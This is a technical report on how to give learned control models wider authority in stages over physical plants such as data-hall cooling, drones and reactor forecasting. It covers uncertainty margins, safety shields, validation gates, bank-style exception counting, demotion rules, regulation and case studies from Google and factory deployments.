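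The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts without breaking a limit, whereas the same learning method broke limits without the filter. The filter also intervened less often as the model became more accurate. The filter's plans could enter only conditions where the model's σ was small, and each attempt added data that made σ small in more conditions.

A drop in the number of interventions is welcome but is poor evidence for relaxing limits further. The number can fall because the model has improved, because the learning controller has stopped proposing risky actions, or because σ has become too small and the filter is letting dangerous actions through.

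Changing an unsafe action as little as possible can also give poor results. Koller and colleagues describe a system that can step left, step right or stay where it is. The largest reward is on the left, which is unsafe, and a smaller one is on the right. The learning controller always proposes a step left, and the closest safe action is to stay, so the system never moves. To avoid this, they plan for safety and performance together instead of correcting an action after it is chosen.

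### Checking that the model still fits

A Gaussian process calculates σ from where the past measurements lie, not from how well it predicted them. If a heat exchanger clogs, the predictions get worse but σ stays small, so the permitted range does not narrow.

Wabersich and Zeilinger built their filter on earlier work that addresses this problem. In *A general safety framework for learning-based control in uncertain robotic systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues compare new measurements with the model's bounds while the system is running. Their safety controller steps in when the system nears the edge of its safe set or when recent measurements cast doubt on the bounds. They demonstrated the framework on a quadrotor drone.

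In a simple version for the data hall, the engineers would count how often the measured temperature falls outside the model's 95 per cent interval. They should expect one such miss in 20 independent hours. Four or more misses would occur by chance only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so that many would be a good reason to widen the guard band. However, real misses cluster, so one unusual afternoon could produce all four.

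This check works only after the errors have occurred. Yarzada and Torng describe a check that works beforehand, in their software for configuring chips under a power limit. The software compares each new design with the range of designs used to set the margin. If the design falls outside that range, the software can apply a larger margin or request more measurements. A range check cannot detect a clogged heat exchanger, because every input stays within its usual range, but the count of misses could reveal it.

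### Setting a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction needs no limit on how complicated the system is. It sets the margin from a high quantile of past validation errors.

Suppose the data hall has nine validation hours, and the model underestimated demand by these amounts, in kilowatts, with overestimates counted as zero:

0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 18, 34

For a margin that holds 80 per cent of the time, the engineers add one to the number of errors and multiply the result by 0.8. That gives 8, so they use the eighth-smallest error, 18 kW, as the margin. If the model predicts 350 kW, the plant prepares for 368 kW.

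The next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the other nine. Only two of those places are above the eighth of the nine errors, so the chance of a shortfall greater than 18 kW is at most 2 in 10. This reasoning works for any model, but a worse model gets a larger margin.

The engineers could also use the margin to decide when to release the wider range. The plant has 30 kW to spare on a hot afternoon, so they might wait until the margin is below 30 kW. These nine errors would meet that condition at 80 per cent confidence but not at 90 per cent, where the margin is the largest error, 34 kW.

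An error bound needs a sample of at least 19 errors for 95 per cent confidence, 99 for 99 per cent and 199 for 99.5 per cent. Yarzada and Torng wanted 99.5 per cent but had only 24 errors, which can support at most 96 per cent, so their software used a cautious fallback margin. All the chips it configured stayed under the power limit, but this does not test the 99.5 per cent guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average over the samples that the engineers might have drawn. With a sample of only nine errors, about one margin in 14 would cover less than 60 per cent of future hours. The guarantee averages over conditions too. Heat waves fill 5 per cent of the data hall's hours, so a 95 per cent margin could be too small in every heat-wave hour, hold in all the others, and still meet its target exactly. The engineers could calculate a separate margin for heat waves, but they would need enough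 independent heat-wave data.

### When conditions drift

Conformal prediction assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Relaxing a limit breaks this assumption, because the past errors come from the old range. If the servers' fans add 20 kW of unpredicted heat at 22 °C, the prediction is 20 kW too low even in an hour that the model would otherwise have predicted exactly, and that is more than the 18 kW margin. At most two of the nine hours above would stay within the margin.

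Weighted conformal prediction gives recent errors more influence. An error from i steps ago commonly gets a weight of ρ^i, with ρ a little below 1. At ρ = 0.99 and one error an hour, errors from the last three days carry about half the total weight, so the margin starts to adjust within days.

Forgetting past errors faster lowers the maximum confidence the engineers can have. The method gives the next, unknown error a weight of 1 and treats it as infinitely large. At ρ = 0.99, all past errors together weigh at most 99, so the highest possible confidence is 99 per cent. At ρ = 0.9, they weigh at most 9, so any confidence above 90 per cent would need an infinite margin.

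Weighting only partly restores the guarantee, because coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how much the weighted past differs from the present. On the first day of a heat wave, the margin still reflects mild weather. By the following summer, the previous summer's heat waves have almost no weight. Weighting past hours by how similar their weather was to the current weather would keep that evidence, if the hall has recorded any similar hours.

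In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested a recency-weighted margin on a 38-gram drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in a 7.6-metre-per-second wind while staying at least a metre from the centres of two obstacles. A neural network learned how the wind changed the drone's motion, and the software set the margin from about one second of recent errors, with a target of covering 90 per cent of them.

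| Controller | Share of time too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, without a learned model of the wind | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Learned in flight, after 500 measurements | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learned in flight, after 2,400 measurements | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Learned before the flight, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Learned before the flight, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

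The learned controllers flew closer to the obstacles, as the team intended, but crossed the limit more often. Pan and colleagues say their method guarantees safety at all times, which these flights contradict. The drone makes about 100 decisions a second, and a margin that covers 90 per cent of errors can be too small in 10 per cent of them. Most of those misses did no harm, presumably because the drone was far from an obstacle or the error pushed it away from one. The rate of breaches therefore depended on the route as well as the margin.

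In simulation, the target was to cover only 60 per cent of errors. The margins of the models that learned in flight covered 57 to 67 per cent, and the drone never came too close. Coverage started below the target and took about 1,000 measurements, or ten seconds, to reach it. Weighting old errors cannot help until there are enough of them.

Pan and colleagues also derived a stricter bound by assuming limits on how quickly the disturbance can change. In simulations with one obstacle, it kept the drone an average of 1.1 to 2.6 metres from the limit, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 metres for the simpler margin. When the disturbance varied over time, the stricter bound left more distance than a cautious controller that learned no model.

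### Shields that learn their own model

A shield is similar to a safety filter, but it blocks actions from a fixed list instead of adjusting them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied shields that start with no information about how risky each action is. They tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times.

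The shield is given the possible outcomes of each action but estimates their probabilities from experience. It normally permits an action only if there is at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest one and any within one percentage point of it. The software recalculates the estimates after every 1,000 attempts at the task.

With little data, each probability can only be estimated as a wide interval. Suppose an action has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of leading to an accident, and the operators accept up to 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it. The interval narrows with more trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such intervals, an action that led to an accident in 10 per cent of 100 trials has an upper limit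 of about 24 per cent. After 1,000 trials with the same accident rate, the upper limit is about 14 per cent and both shields permit the action.

The two kinds of shield differed most before the first update. Almost every action failed the robust test, so the robust shield mostly fell back on the least risky options, while the optimistic shield permitted nearly everything. After one or two updates, most shields were using the normal rule in four of the five environments. The estimates improved more slowly in the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random.

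In most environments, a robust shield that learned the probabilities during training allowed about as many accidents in that period as one that knew the true probabilities. But robust shields were not always safer. In the aircraft task, the learner found an imperfect route early, and the robust shield kept the learner on it because it looked safer than routes the learner had tried less often.

Brorholt and colleagues had the learner ignore the shield and choose a random action at 5 per cent of steps. Without this, it stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better ones. At the same rate, the data hall would get a random setpoint about every 20 hours. Short supervised trials could gather the same kind of information at less risk.

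They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, which is the reverse of staged release. This makes sense if early accidents do little harm, as in a simulation.

The length of the shield's lookahead mattered as much as the estimates. In one environment, the learner earned rewards by flying close to a gravity well, and in another it chose between a safe road and a dangerous road with higher rewards.

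| Steps ahead | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe attempts | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0% |

All these shields accepted up to a 5 per cent risk over the steps they considered. A learner that takes nearly a 5 per cent risk every six steps soon accumulates a large total risk, and the shield does not track the risk already taken. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead did not block the choice of the dangerous road. Looking further ahead greatly reduced the reward.

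Updating the shield more often did not reliably make the final controller safer. With an update every 250 attempts, the controller was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of aircraft attempts, compared with 7.0 per cent with an update every 2,000. Near the gravity well, it was unsafe in 0 per cent of attempts with the more frequent updates and 8.2 per cent with the less frequent ones.

### What the bounds cost

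Yarzada and Torng give the most direct comparison of the drawbacks of different margins. They applied three margins to the same power model and the same eight programs.

| Margin | How the software set it | Clock speed kept | Median power left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guard band | Added 45% to every prediction | 65% | 31% |
| Conformal mode | Used held-out errors, with the fallback margin | 74% | 22% |
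| Error bounds | Assumed the worst permitted error for each type of component | 81% | 14% |

A 45 per cent guard band leaves 31 per cent of the limit unused when the prediction is exactly right. The median was almost the same, so a typical program needed little or none of the band. But the model's error exceeded 30 per cent for several programs in the wider test set, and a fixed band must cover the worst of them.

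The error bounds kept the most speed, although they seem to offer the strongest guarantee. If every component's true power use lies within its stated interval, the chip cannot exceed the limit. The amount of power left unused therefore depended on how wide the engineers made the intervals. When they allowed only for errors in fitting the model, the median unused power was 5.5 per cent and the chips ran 8 per cent faster. Adding allowances for different workloads, changes in voltage and temperature, and unfamiliar conditions raised the unused power to 14 per cent.

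Engineers can estimate most of these allowances from tests, but not the one for unfamiliar conditions, because they have no data from those conditions. An operator who chose the method that preserved the most speed would tend to pick the one with the most optimistic assumptions.

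## What should a gate check, and when should control be taken back?

A gate should check the model's largest errors as well as its average error, separately in each high-stakes regime. Operators should take control back after a single serious error, without waiting for the average to rise, and should return it to the model slowly. Engineers working on reactor models and robot arms have tested parts of this scheme, and bank supervisors have used a related one since the 1990s.

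### Blocking a better average with worse extremes

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) tests a gate that checks more than the average error. The data came from a test rig with the main parts of a pressurised-water reactor and a heater in place of nuclear fuel. A learned model read the last 60 seconds of measurements and forecast 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates for the next 10 seconds. It did not control the rig, so the gate decided only which model made the forecasts.

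The team trained seven kinds of model on records of normal operation, a power reduction and a blackout, and put the most accurate one into service. They then replayed two transients (periods of changing conditions) unlike anything in those records. In one, a heat pipe carried heat away by a new route, and in the other, power and flow followed a new schedule. They ran each method three times per transient, with a different random seed for training each time, which gave six results per method.

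While one model made the forecasts, the software trained possible replacements in the background. A replacement took over only if it cut the mean absolute error by at least 0.02 and did not worsen any of five other measures:

- the share of forecasts with an average error at or above a warning level of 5
- the RMSE
- the 95th percentile of the errors
- the average of the largest errors
- the share of predictions that the software had to clip, or cut back to a physically plausible value

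| Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Forecasts at or above the warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 35.38 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 | 35.19 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules for when to retrain | 6.54 | 34.60 | 46.4% |
| Background retraining with agent review | 5.72 | 33.18 | 35.8% |

In the last row, five language-model agents reviewed every step. They diagnosed errors, suggested replacements and could recommend a veto, but the final decision followed the gate's fixed rules.

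The best method cut the mean error by 19 per cent but the RMSE by only 6 per cent, so large errors remained, mostly in the flow rates. Even its mean error stayed above the warning level. The gate had kept the largest errors from growing when one model replaced another, but it could not make them small.

The study gives good evidence that updating the model helped in these two transients, but little evidence about which method is best. Lim and colleagues found that the uncertainty ranges of the adaptive methods overlapped. The six results also cover only two sets of conditions, which differed greatly. The frozen model averaged 56.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. If it scored the same in all three repeats of each transient, its forecasts reached the warning level about 98 per cent of the time in one transient and 15 per cent in the other.

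The warning level is hard to interpret because the average mixes temperatures, pressures and flow rates. If 76 of the quantities had an error of 1 and the 77th had an error of 300, the average would be 4.9 and no warning would appear. Engineers would do better to divide each error by the error they can tolerate in that quantity before averaging.

A rule against any worsening also rejects good models by chance. Suppose a replacement has the same extremes as the current model. On a limited sample, it will look slightly worse on each measure about half the time. If the first four measures in the list were independent, it would pass all four only 6 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the measures rise and fall together.

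Engineers can allow a small tolerance, such as 5 per cent, but it compounds with each replacement. Ten replacements that each made the extremes 5 per cent worse would make them 63 per cent worse overall. The gate therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

### Counting bad outcomes

A gate can also ignore ordinary errors and count only bad outcomes. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets rules that do this for the models banks use to estimate trading risk. Each day, a bank's model calculates a value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. In the 2023 version of the committee's *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions in the latest 250 trading days sets a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

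| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the model |

Capital protects a bank from forecast errors much as a guard band protects a plant. A bank that moves from green to red must hold a third more capital. The same rule would raise the data hall's margin from 18 kW to 24 kW.

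The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of the steps. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98 per cent of days. If losses followed a bell curve, multiplying the model's estimates by about 1.14 would restore 99 per cent coverage, and the step from 1.50 to 1.70 is nearly the same proportional increase. Very large losses are more common in real markets than a bell curve implies, so the correction needed may be bigger.

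This count would catch the data hall's retrained model, which has a MAPE of 3.9 per cent. Suppose the engineers call a day bad if, in any hour, demand exceeds the prediction by more than the plant's 30 kW of spare capacity. The retrained model has no bad days in ordinary weather, but every heat-wave day is bad. If 5 per cent of days fall in heat waves, it would have 12 or 13 bad days in 250, well into the red zone.

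Counts are much worse at detecting moderately bad models. The Basel Committee gives these probabilities for 250 independent days:

| Days the model really covers | Chance of a green result | Chance of avoiding red |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 99.97% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions still gets a green result nearly half the time, and an accurate model misses green about one time in nine. No single threshold keeps both mistakes rare, so the Committee chose three zones. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting.

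What the count shows also depends on when the exceptions occur. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the system, assumed that each day's result was independent of the others. But O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that exceptions at large US banks were excessive and clustered during the financial crisis, although the banks' risk estimates were too cautious before and after it. A count from a year of calm markets was therefore little evidence of how the estimates would perform in the crisis. Likewise, a data hall's count from September to May would be green however badly the model performed in heat waves.

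With counting, a 31 kW miss also weighs the same as a 160 kW miss, and a model that always predicts far too much demand gets a perfect score.

Two details of the bank rules would suit a plant. Missing data count as an exception, so a broken sensor cannot improve a model's record. Banks must also count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once as if nobody had traded after the model made its estimate, and use the higher count. If an operator in a data hall restores 20 °C just in time to prevent a breach, the log records no breach, but the engineers should still count that hour against the model.

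### Granting authority by regime or by case

All the gates so far pass or fail the whole model, even if it is excellent in mild weather and dangerous in heat waves. The alternative is to give the model control only in the conditions where it has passed.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version for robots and self-driving cars. The software stores a separate list of permitted autonomy levels for every combination of situation and action. At the lowest level, a person does the task. At the second, the robot must ask before acting, at the third it may act under supervision, and at the fourth it may act alone. The designers set tighter starting limits where failure would be more serious, such as near pedestrians, and the robot needs a person's permission before it tries a higher level.

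In a simulation, a delivery robot learned which crossings and doors it could handle on one route across a campus. On the first trip, it asked for approval on 46 per cent of its actions. By trip 150, it did 87.5 per cent of them alone and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 responses from people to reach that level.

The robot learned slowly about places it seldom visited. After those 150 trips, it used the best level in nearly all the situations it still met on its route, but in only about 90 per cent of all situations on the campus. When its destinations varied, it took about 450 trips to learn the whole campus. A controller would have the same difficulty learning about heat waves, because they are rare.

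The method also depends on the robot being able to tell situations apart. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. If it cannot tell push doors from pull doors, a person's correct answers look random, and it settles on a low level of autonomy for all doors. The robot's authority also depends on what people believe about it, so a supervisor who approves too readily will teach it to act alone too often.

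For the data hall, the engineers would need a sign of a heat wave that is available before the hour begins, such as the outdoor temperature and the weather forecast. They should not use the model's own prediction, because the retrained model predicts only 240 kW in a heat wave with 400 kW of demand.

A finer approach is to check each case separately, without a list of regimes. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built a learned model to imitate MAAP, a much slower simulator of reactor accidents. The model forecasts ten quantities over the 72 hours after a reactor loses its component cooling water. The software then measures how far the forecast conditions are from the training data, accounting for how the quantities normally vary together. It accepts the forecast if this distance is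 below a cut-off and otherwise sends the case to MAAP.

In the main test, the software accepted 202 of 550 accident cases and sent the other 348 to the simulator. A forecast counted as a statistical failure if it was less accurate than using each quantity's average for that accident. Eighteen forecasts failed, and the software sent all of them to the simulator. Because none of the 202 accepted forecasts failed, the zero-failure formula gives a failure rate among accepted cases of at most 1.47 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

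That limit is weaker than it looks because Jeong and colleagues chose the cut-off by comparing several options on the same accident cases. They acknowledge this, call the limit nominal and recommend retesting on new cases. They also say that the distance is not a safety gate.

The accepted forecasts did much worse on a check closer to safety. It compared each forecast with the simulator on the peak temperature where coolant leaves the reactor core, and on when the temperature there reached 1,477 kelvin. A forecast failed if the peak was off by more than 100 degrees, if the timing was off by more than an hour, or if only the forecast or only the simulator reached 1,477 kelvin. Across four versions of the model trained with different seeds, an average of 8.8 per cent of accepted forecasts failed. Without screening, 21.3 per cent of the main version's forecasts failed.

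The distance was therefore good at finding forecasts that were wrong overall, but only slightly better than chance at ranking the dangerous temperature errors. The two failures can also occur separately, since the forecast with the worst overall fit missed the peak temperature by only 39 degrees, which was within the limit. A plant that screens individual cases should test whether the screen catches the error that causes harm.

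Screening by distance can also miss an error, because a wrong forecast may look ordinary. The retrained model's 240 kW prediction would pass a screen that checked only forecast demand, but one that used measured outdoor temperature could catch it.

### When to take control back

A model is promoted on its past performance, and demotion protects the plant if that performance does not last. *Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), recommends a general pattern for demotion in which each warning signal is linked to an action agreed in advance. If a signal crosses its threshold, the system narrows the permitted actions. If the signal keeps crossing it, a conservative controller takes over. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action.

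Useful signals include near misses and the distance left to a safety limit. Both can change within minutes, while the data hall's running average could take two weeks to show a serious problem. The average can still reveal slow changes, such as a clogging heat exchanger, that never cause a single large miss.

Control should be taken back quickly, because doing so unnecessarily costs little. Suppose the hall's cooling plant uses 100 kW at a setpoint of 20 °C and 15 per cent less at 22 °C. Returning to 20 °C for a week wastes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, or $250 at 10 cents each. If overheating would cost $1 million, taking control back is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents overheating is more than about 1 in 4,000.

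With such a low bar for withdrawal, false alarms will be common. If the data hall used the same threshold in both directions, promoting a model when its MAPE fell below 5 per cent and demoting it when its MAPE rose above 5 per cent, a model with a MAPE near 5 per cent would change stage repeatedly by chance. Setpoints would move each time, and operators would soon ignore the alerts.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses separate thresholds to switch control of two robot arms between a learned controller and a person. Its monitor scores the camera images and the proposed movement by comparing them with those from successful runs. The learned controller loses control if either score falls among the worst 5 per cent of scores from successful demonstrations, and regains it when both scores are outside the worst 30 per cent. Each switch requires two consecutive results that meet its condition.

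In ten runs where the team moved a box and made the robot miss its grip, the monitor handed control to the person every time. It did not interrupt any of ten undisturbed runs. A rival monitor with a single threshold interrupted nine of its ten undisturbed runs, and could take control away again immediately after returning it. With only ten undisturbed runs, the first monitor's true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26 per cent. Two consecutive checks take less than half a second on a robot arm, but a cooling plant would need days or weeks of good results before returning control.

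Regaining the use of a model takes much longer under the bank rules. A trading desk loses the use of its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year, nearly five times the expected number, and must then calculate its capital by a standard formula. A desk also loses its model if the profits and losses the model calculates differ too much from the bank's own accounts. The Basel Committee lets a desk that has failed this test use its model again only if it passes the test clearly and has had an acceptable number of exceptions over the past 12 months.

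That standard formula is always available, but a plant's fallback may not be. Suppose the limit for air entering the servers is 27 °C, and the data hall restores the fallback controller at 26 °C. The plant then has five minutes to deliver colder air if the air warms by 0.2 °C a minute, but only one minute if a chiller has failed and the air warms by 1 °C a minute. Engineers therefore need to calculate the switching point from the fastest rise they expect and the plant's slowest response, and to check that enough cooling capacity remains. They also need to practise the switch, because a fallback controller that has not run for a year may have outdated settings.

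An older version of the learned model is a poor fallback, and a simple controller that does not depend on the model's predictions is safer. In the reactor-rig study, Lim and colleagues wrote a rule to restore the last stable model if the error stayed at or above a critical level of 8, but disabled it for the reported tests. The software restored an earlier model only if the current one produced unusable numbers or if more than 2 per cent of its predictions needed clipping. A model with a critical error could therefore stay in use until a better one passed the gate. Restoring its predecessor might not have helped, since the original model had the highest average error of all the methods in the new conditions.

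### Rebuilding the data hall's gate

The original gate to wide control asked for 2,000 hourly samples and a MAPE below 5 per cent. The rebuilt one gives each regime its own stage. To move up a stage in a regime, the model must meet all of these conditions:

- The 95 per cent upper limit on its MAPE in that regime is below 5 per cent.
- Demand has not exceeded the prediction by more than 30 kW in the last 59 days of mild weather or, for heat waves, in the last 14 heat waves.
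- Short supervised trials at the next range have gone as predicted.
- The operator approves.

The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the rate of bad days after 59 clean days, and an upper bound of 20 per cent on the chance of a bad miss in the next heat wave after 14 clean ones. A new model that would replace one already in service must also have an RMSE and a 99th percentile error no more than 5 per cent higher than those of a fixed reference model.

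The next table applies the main checks to the retrained model, with the original model as the reference.

| Check | Original model | Retrained model | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE over all hours | 4.1% | 3.9% | Pass |
| RMSE | 23.5 kW | 36.1 kW | Fail |
| 99th percentile of percentage error | 25% | 40% | Fail |
| Underestimate in ordinary hours | 7.5 kW | 5 kW | Pass |
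| Underestimate in heat waves | 100 kW | 160 kW | Fail |

The old gate would have accepted the retrained model, but the new one rejects it for three reasons. The original model stays in service, but it also fails the heat-wave check, so it can gain wide control only in mild weather. The fallback controller runs the hall in heat waves.

The engineers might want to use the retrained model only in mild weather, where it is more accurate. That would make the weather check more important, because if the check detected a heat wave an hour late, the plant's cooling shortfall during that hour would be much larger with the retrained model than with the original.

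Control moves back down under looser evidence and without anyone's approval:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Air entering the servers reaches 26 °C, or its sensor fails | The fallback controller takes over at once, and the model returns to shadow mode in that regime |
| Demand exceeds the prediction by more than 30 kW, or an hour's data are missing | The model drops one stage in that regime, and the count of clean days or heat waves restarts |
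| MAPE over the regime's latest 2,000 hours rises above 6% | The model drops one stage in that regime |
| Weather or server load is unlike any validated hour | The fallback controller acts until conditions return to the familiar range |

With the strong autocorrelation assumed earlier, a model needs a measured MAPE of about 4 per cent over 2,000 hours to keep the upper limit on its error below 5 per cent. It then moves back a stage only if its MAPE rises above 6 per cent. The gap between 4 and 6 per cent is more than three times the standard error, so chance alone would seldom move the model back.

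The engineers should lower the 30 kW threshold during heat waves if hot air cuts the chillers' capacity. They could replace the count of clean days with an error bound if they can justify the bound's assumptions.

### What the extra checks cost

In mild weather, the new gate need not be much slower than the original, since 59 days is less than the 12 weeks the original needed to collect 2,000 hours. Bad luck can lengthen the wait. A model that averages 1 bad day in 100 would fail 45 per cent of its attempts at 59 clean days. The engineers could decide in advance to require 93 days with at most one bad day, which supports the same 5 per cent limit and rejects fewer good models. Both plans rely on the days being independent.

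Heat waves are a much harder problem. If the hall has three a year, it needs nearly five years to record 14. Showing that the chance of a bad miss is below 10 per cent would take 29 heat waves without one, or almost ten years, and showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about a century. The servers, the chillers and the model would all change long before then. For the rarest regimes, such as a heat wave with a failed chiller, one hall may never collect enough data to open the gate.

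Leaving the fallback controller in charge during heat waves loses only about 8 per cent of the possible savings, if warmer air saves the same percentage of power in all weather. Heat waves fill 5 per cent of the hall's hours and account for about 8 per cent of its total cooling demand.

A strict screen for unfamiliar conditions leaves the learned model in control less often. The software that screened nuclear accident forecasts accepted only 37 per cent of cases. A data hall with a similar screen would run under the fallback controller most of the time and gather little data at warmer setpoints.

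### What current rules ask for

Current rules do not set an error threshold for giving a learned model more control. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to declare their accuracy, the metrics behind it, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it in the instructions for use. A provider could therefore declare a MAPE of 3.9 per cent, but would also have to say that heat waves could affect that accuracy. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, so these duties would cover some plant controllers but not every energy-saving tool.

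The Act also requires designers to let people override a high-risk system or stop it safely. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not trigger a new assessment. That gives providers a reason to write down the stages, gates and demotion rules before the system starts work.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI with the computers that run industrial equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety and to install failsafes so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. It also warns against letting language models make safety decisions. In the reactor-rig study, the language-model agents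 could recommend a replacement, but only the fixed rules could approve it.

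## What have deployments shown?

Learned controllers have run cooling plants, production lines and computing services, in some cases for years, and their developers report few serious problems. But none of the developers covered here report widening a controller's range because its error had fallen below a threshold. They released control for other reasons, such as the operators' workload, a comparison with the old system or the approval of people on site.

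### Google's data centres

Google first used learned models only to advise its operators. In 2016 its engineers reported that neural-network recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised that claim because it was not peer-reviewed or reproducible.

In 2017 the software began to control the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators prompted the change. They had learned useful practices from the software's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, so they asked whether the software could achieve the same savings on its own.

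Every five minutes, Google's new controller discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checked the chosen action again. If the controller broke a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old rules at any time.

Google also kept the range of permitted actions narrow at first and planned to widen it "as the technology matures". Gamble and Gao give no error threshold, sample count or date for widening it. Their confidence test checked one action at a time, so it could block a doubtful setting but did not determine the width of the range.

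Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The extra data may have contributed, but the comparison was with the plants' own past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could also account for part of the rise. One operator praised the software for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water, a saving that depends on the season. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe but do not count incidents or near misses.

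An experiment by Lazic and colleagues on one of Google's server floors had clearer stages. According to *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021), the software first varied the fan speeds and water flow at random within a limited range. After a few hours, it fitted a linear model and began to control the floor. The survey doesn't give the width of that range or any accuracy the model had to reach.

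According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the team compared the controller with a version that treated its own model as accurate and with the existing local controllers. The local controllers were proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers, a common type that adjusts a setting according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off, and how fast the gap is changing. The reported saving was 17.9 per cent of cooling costs.

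The later trials by Luo and colleagues moved from historical records to full control on alternate days. The team retrained the model every day, and the room it had to act could change every day too. It consisted of several neural networks, and the controller rejected an action unless

average prediction + α × spread between the networks ≤ limit

where α sets the level of caution. As the networks came to agree, the controller could move closer to the limit without passing any gate. Networks trained on the same records can agree and still be wrong.

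Luo and colleagues report that the controller satisfied the system's constraints, but also that the facilities could tolerate a small amount of violation and that they adjusted the controller by hand when necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". The learned controller ran on alternate days for three months at two sites, or about 90 days in total. Even if there had been no violations on any of those days, the true rate could be as high as about 1 day in 30 under the zero-failure formula.

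### An accurate twin without a live trial

The 2026 DCVerse study has the lowest errors of the cooling projects. Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation that operators update to match a real plant, and calibrated it on the data centre's historical records. Its MAPE was 1.58 per cent for cooling load and 1.86 per cent for the plant's total power, both well below the running example's 5 per cent gate.

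These figures measure how closely the twin matched the records after calibration. They may not be validation errors, because the study does not describe a separate set of records for testing. They were also not used to decide when to release control. The team trained many controllers inside the twin and discarded those that used too much energy, broke limits or did not converge on a strategy. In the full design, the twin would also test each action before the plant carried it out, and an expert could approve, change or reject the action.

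The abstract describes case studies on a real cooling system, but the energy results come from a digital twin of it. A controller that adjusted only the air supply saved 3.08 per cent of energy compared with standard rules, and one that also adjusted the chilled water saved 4.09 per cent. Both kept the simulated servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

The extra saving from adjusting the water is about 1 per cent, which is smaller than the twin's 1.86 per cent error in total power. The saving could still be real, because an error that affects both simulated controllers equally cancels out when we compare them. But the better controller consistently chose colder water than the other strategies, and if the twin is less accurate at those settings, its errors will not cancel. Zhang and colleagues say the method still needs wider testing in real data centres.

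In industry surveys, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. A controller has no effect if operators switch it off, even if it has passed every accuracy test.

### A factory gate for operators' trust

Liveline Technologies, a company that automates factories, has tried to measure that problem. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* describes its software, which has controlled polymer processes in car-parts factories since 2023. The software manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. In each pair, one model predicts how the process will respond, and the other is a control policy, which chooses the settings and is trained using the first model as a simulator.

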